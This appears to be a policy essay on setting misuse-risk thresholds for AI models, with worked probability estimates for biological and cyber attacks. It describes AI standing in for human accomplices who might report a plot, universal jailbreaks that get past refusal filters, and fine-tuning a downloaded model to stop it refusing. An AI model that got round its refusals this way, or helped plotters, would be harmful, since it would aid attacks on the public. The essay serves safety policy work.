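A model can also make people more dangerous without giving them any skill they lack. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". Such users may already have much of the skill they need, and a model would save them time. They may also have been doing ordinary research, which can look like weapons work.

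*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training. Part of the evidence was that the model saves even experts substantial time. Saving experts time is different from teaching beginners, and it could matter even if the model taught beginners nothing.

A model may also replace accomplices. Human helpers can refuse, argue, or go to the police. Suppose a plot needs five helpers, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If AI replaces four of the five and never reports anyone, that chance rises to 80%, even though the plotter's skill and motives are unchanged.

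Willingness matters most where few people have the necessary skill. Suppose that 300 specialists in the world could design a new weapon, and one specialist in a thousand would be willing to help a terrorist group. The chance that even one of the 300 was willing would be only about 26%. The group would also have to find that person without first asking someone who would report it. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers this case well, because it concerns replacing a specialist whom the group would otherwise have to recruit. But the wording treats the specialists' expertise as the barrier, when their consciences may be nearly as important.

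Righetti's model covers groups of up to five people and includes the share of able people who are willing. If each member of a group must agree, the willingness of potential helpers matters as well as that of leaders. An AI system that lets one person do the work of five could therefore increase attacks even if nobody became more willing.

### When the model refuses

Refusals by the AI system can restore some of the restraint that human helpers provided. Anthropic expects a non-expert making a biological weapon to need dozens of exchanges with a model over weeks or months. Suppose the attacker needs 40 answers, and the developer has a 5% chance of catching each request and banning the attacker. The chance of getting all 40 answers without being caught is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the developer would stop most such projects even though it misses most individual requests.

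The calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being blocked. But a single jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into answering questions it should refuse, could get all 40 requests past the filter. Anthropic therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions without making the answers worse. In February 2026, it reported that it had not found any publicly known universal jailbreaks for its most protected models since May 2025. It had found others through its bug bounty and outside testers, and some took longer to fix than it had hoped.

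A lie that gets past a model's refusals once may work on every copy of that model, whereas a lie that persuades one chemist may alarm the next. Someone who downloads a model can also train it not to refuse, and no company will then see the requests. Good refusals are therefore a reason to set looser limits on who may use a hosted model, but not a reason to release the same model as a download.

For the same reason, refusals shouldn't affect the capability threshold. Anthropic tests dangerous capabilities on versions of its models that it has trained to refuse less often. This shows what an attacker could do after getting around the refusals. The developer can then separately estimate how often attackers would get around them.

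### Thresholds for hours saved

Developers could cover skilled attackers by setting a threshold for time as well as skill. For example, a developer could require stronger safeguards once a model cuts the total time an expert needs for a harmful project by three-quarters. Such a cut would be about as dangerous as quadrupling the number of equally willing experts, based on Righetti's estimate of how quickly people give up. Developers could use this estimate to roughly compare the time a model saves experts with the number of people it newly makes capable.

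OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks already covers some of this, but only if the model automates the work. According to the critique of its policy, AI may help human attackers enormously before it can automate attacks. If a model did 90% of the work and an expert did the rest, the expert could carry out ten times as many attacks, yet someone could argue that the model hadn't automated them.

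To use a time threshold, the developer needs to know how long the whole project takes with and without AI. In Anthropic's crop disease exercise, graders could only guess how long the project would take without AI. The developer also needs a better estimate of how many people give up on longer projects.

Almost any good research assistant saves biologists time, so a badly chosen threshold for time saved would restrict ordinary science. It could also count savings that hardly affect an attack, such as faster planning for a project that is mostly laboratory work. The developer should measure time saved on the whole harmful project, including work the AI can't do.

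### Separate thresholds for novices and experts

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds already distinguish people with basic training from well-funded teams, but neither clearly covers a biologist with a doctorate who works alone on a known virus and wants to finish sooner. In Righetti's model, biologists commit about two-thirds of the attacks that would happen without AI help, so this is a large gap.

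A developer could set a separate threshold for experts. In the same model, doubling the number of able biologists adds 0.0066 attacks a year, while doubling the number of able science graduates adds 0.0030. On those figures, a developer should worry more about doubling the experts. But if newly able graduates were as willing as biologists, they would add 0.030 attacks a year, and the order would reverse. Testing the two groups separately would still require the developer to estimate willingness, but it would make the assumption about each group visible.

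This design needs trials that measure what share of novices and what share of experts the model enables. That would settle whether OpenAI's threshold means 0.01% of novices or all of them. Trials with experts are usually small; in Anthropic's virus exercise, for example, only 10 or 12 biologists used each model. A trial of that size would easily miss a model that enabled one expert in fifty.

Separate thresholds for beginners and experts could also miss people in between, such as laboratory technicians, and teams that include both groups. Suppose a biologist leads four beginners, and AI lets the beginners do routine work that would otherwise need trained staff. In trials, beginners working alone might fail and biologists working alone might improve little, even though AI had made the team much more dangerous.

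### Multiplying newly able people by a range of willingness

A more direct method is to estimate how many people a model would make capable of causing harm and multiply that number by several possible rates of willingness. The next table does this for biological attacks. The lowest and middle rates are Righetti's central estimates for the general public and for biologists, and the highest is the top of Righetti's range for biologists.

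| People newly able | Added attacks a year at 0.01 willing per million | At 0.3 per million | At 3 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.3 | 3 |

A developer can turn this around to set a threshold. If it will accept at most one added attack per century, or 0.01 a year, the largest acceptable number of newly able people is

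people = 0.01 ÷ willingness

That gives a million people at the lowest rate, about 33,000 at the middle rate and about 3,300 at the highest. The developer can then check whether a trial could rule out that many newly able people. At the middle rate, no trial run so far could, since 33,000 is less than 0.2% of the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's model. So the developer would have to add safeguards unless it had strong evidence that willingness was near the bottom of the range.

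The calculation can also account for how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use over the internet, lower for a model limited to vetted users, and possibly above 1 for a model that people can download. If vetting cut the factor to 0.1, the developer could accept ten times as many newly able people among the public. But nobody has measured this factor well, and Anterola and colleagues chose their values only as an illustration.

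The main weakness of this approach is the 300-fold range in willingness rates. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range of plausible values and no clear threshold. They recommend leaving a margin of safety and judging likelihood together with severity. That is a reason to use a rate near the top of the range for an epidemic, while a rate near the middle would be more sensible for a cyberattack that costs a few million dollars.

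A company that wants to release a model could also choose a convenient figure. This would be harder if an independent body set the range before the company tested the model, and revised the range on a fixed schedule. Government agencies with records of secret plots would be better placed than a company to set it.

### Safeguards tied to signs of motive

A developer could watch for changes in willingness instead of predicting it, and tighten its filters if police reported more plots or more users asked for help with weapons. Anthropic already says it would reconsider its safeguards if, among other reasons, the number of potential attackers changed. It also collects some of the evidence needed to detect such changes. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, cyberattacks and biology. But the report covers only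 the most notable cases, so it can't show how common such misuse is.

To detect a change in willingness, a developer needs to know the normal rate of attempts and what share of them it catches. This is practical for fraud because there are many cases. For biology, suppose a developer normally catches two serious attempts a year. By chance, it would catch four or more in about one year in seven, so a doubling in catches would be weak evidence that more people wanted to attack. A better filter would also catch more attempts, even if users' motives hadn't changed.

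Safeguards might come too late if they are added only once evidence of motive is clear, because an attacker may already have the plans or be using another company's model. Signs of motive could justify adding safeguards quickly, but a year without such signs would be a poor reason to remove them from a model that could help start an epidemic.

Developers can also look for evidence about individual users. Anthropic's expanded cyber program offers security professionals who apply and qualify three levels of access to help that it blocks for everyone else. The company has made similar exceptions to its biological filters, including up to 10,000 for one life sciences company and a few hundred for other users. Vetting is meant to keep dangerous abilities among people with a legitimate use for them and a career to lose, which is roughly the pattern Amodei fears AI will break.

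The developer has to know who is using each account and whether their stated purpose is true. It also has to apply the rules to its own partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Vetting is weakest against a qualified person with a hidden motive. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he was the kind of specialist that such a program would approve.
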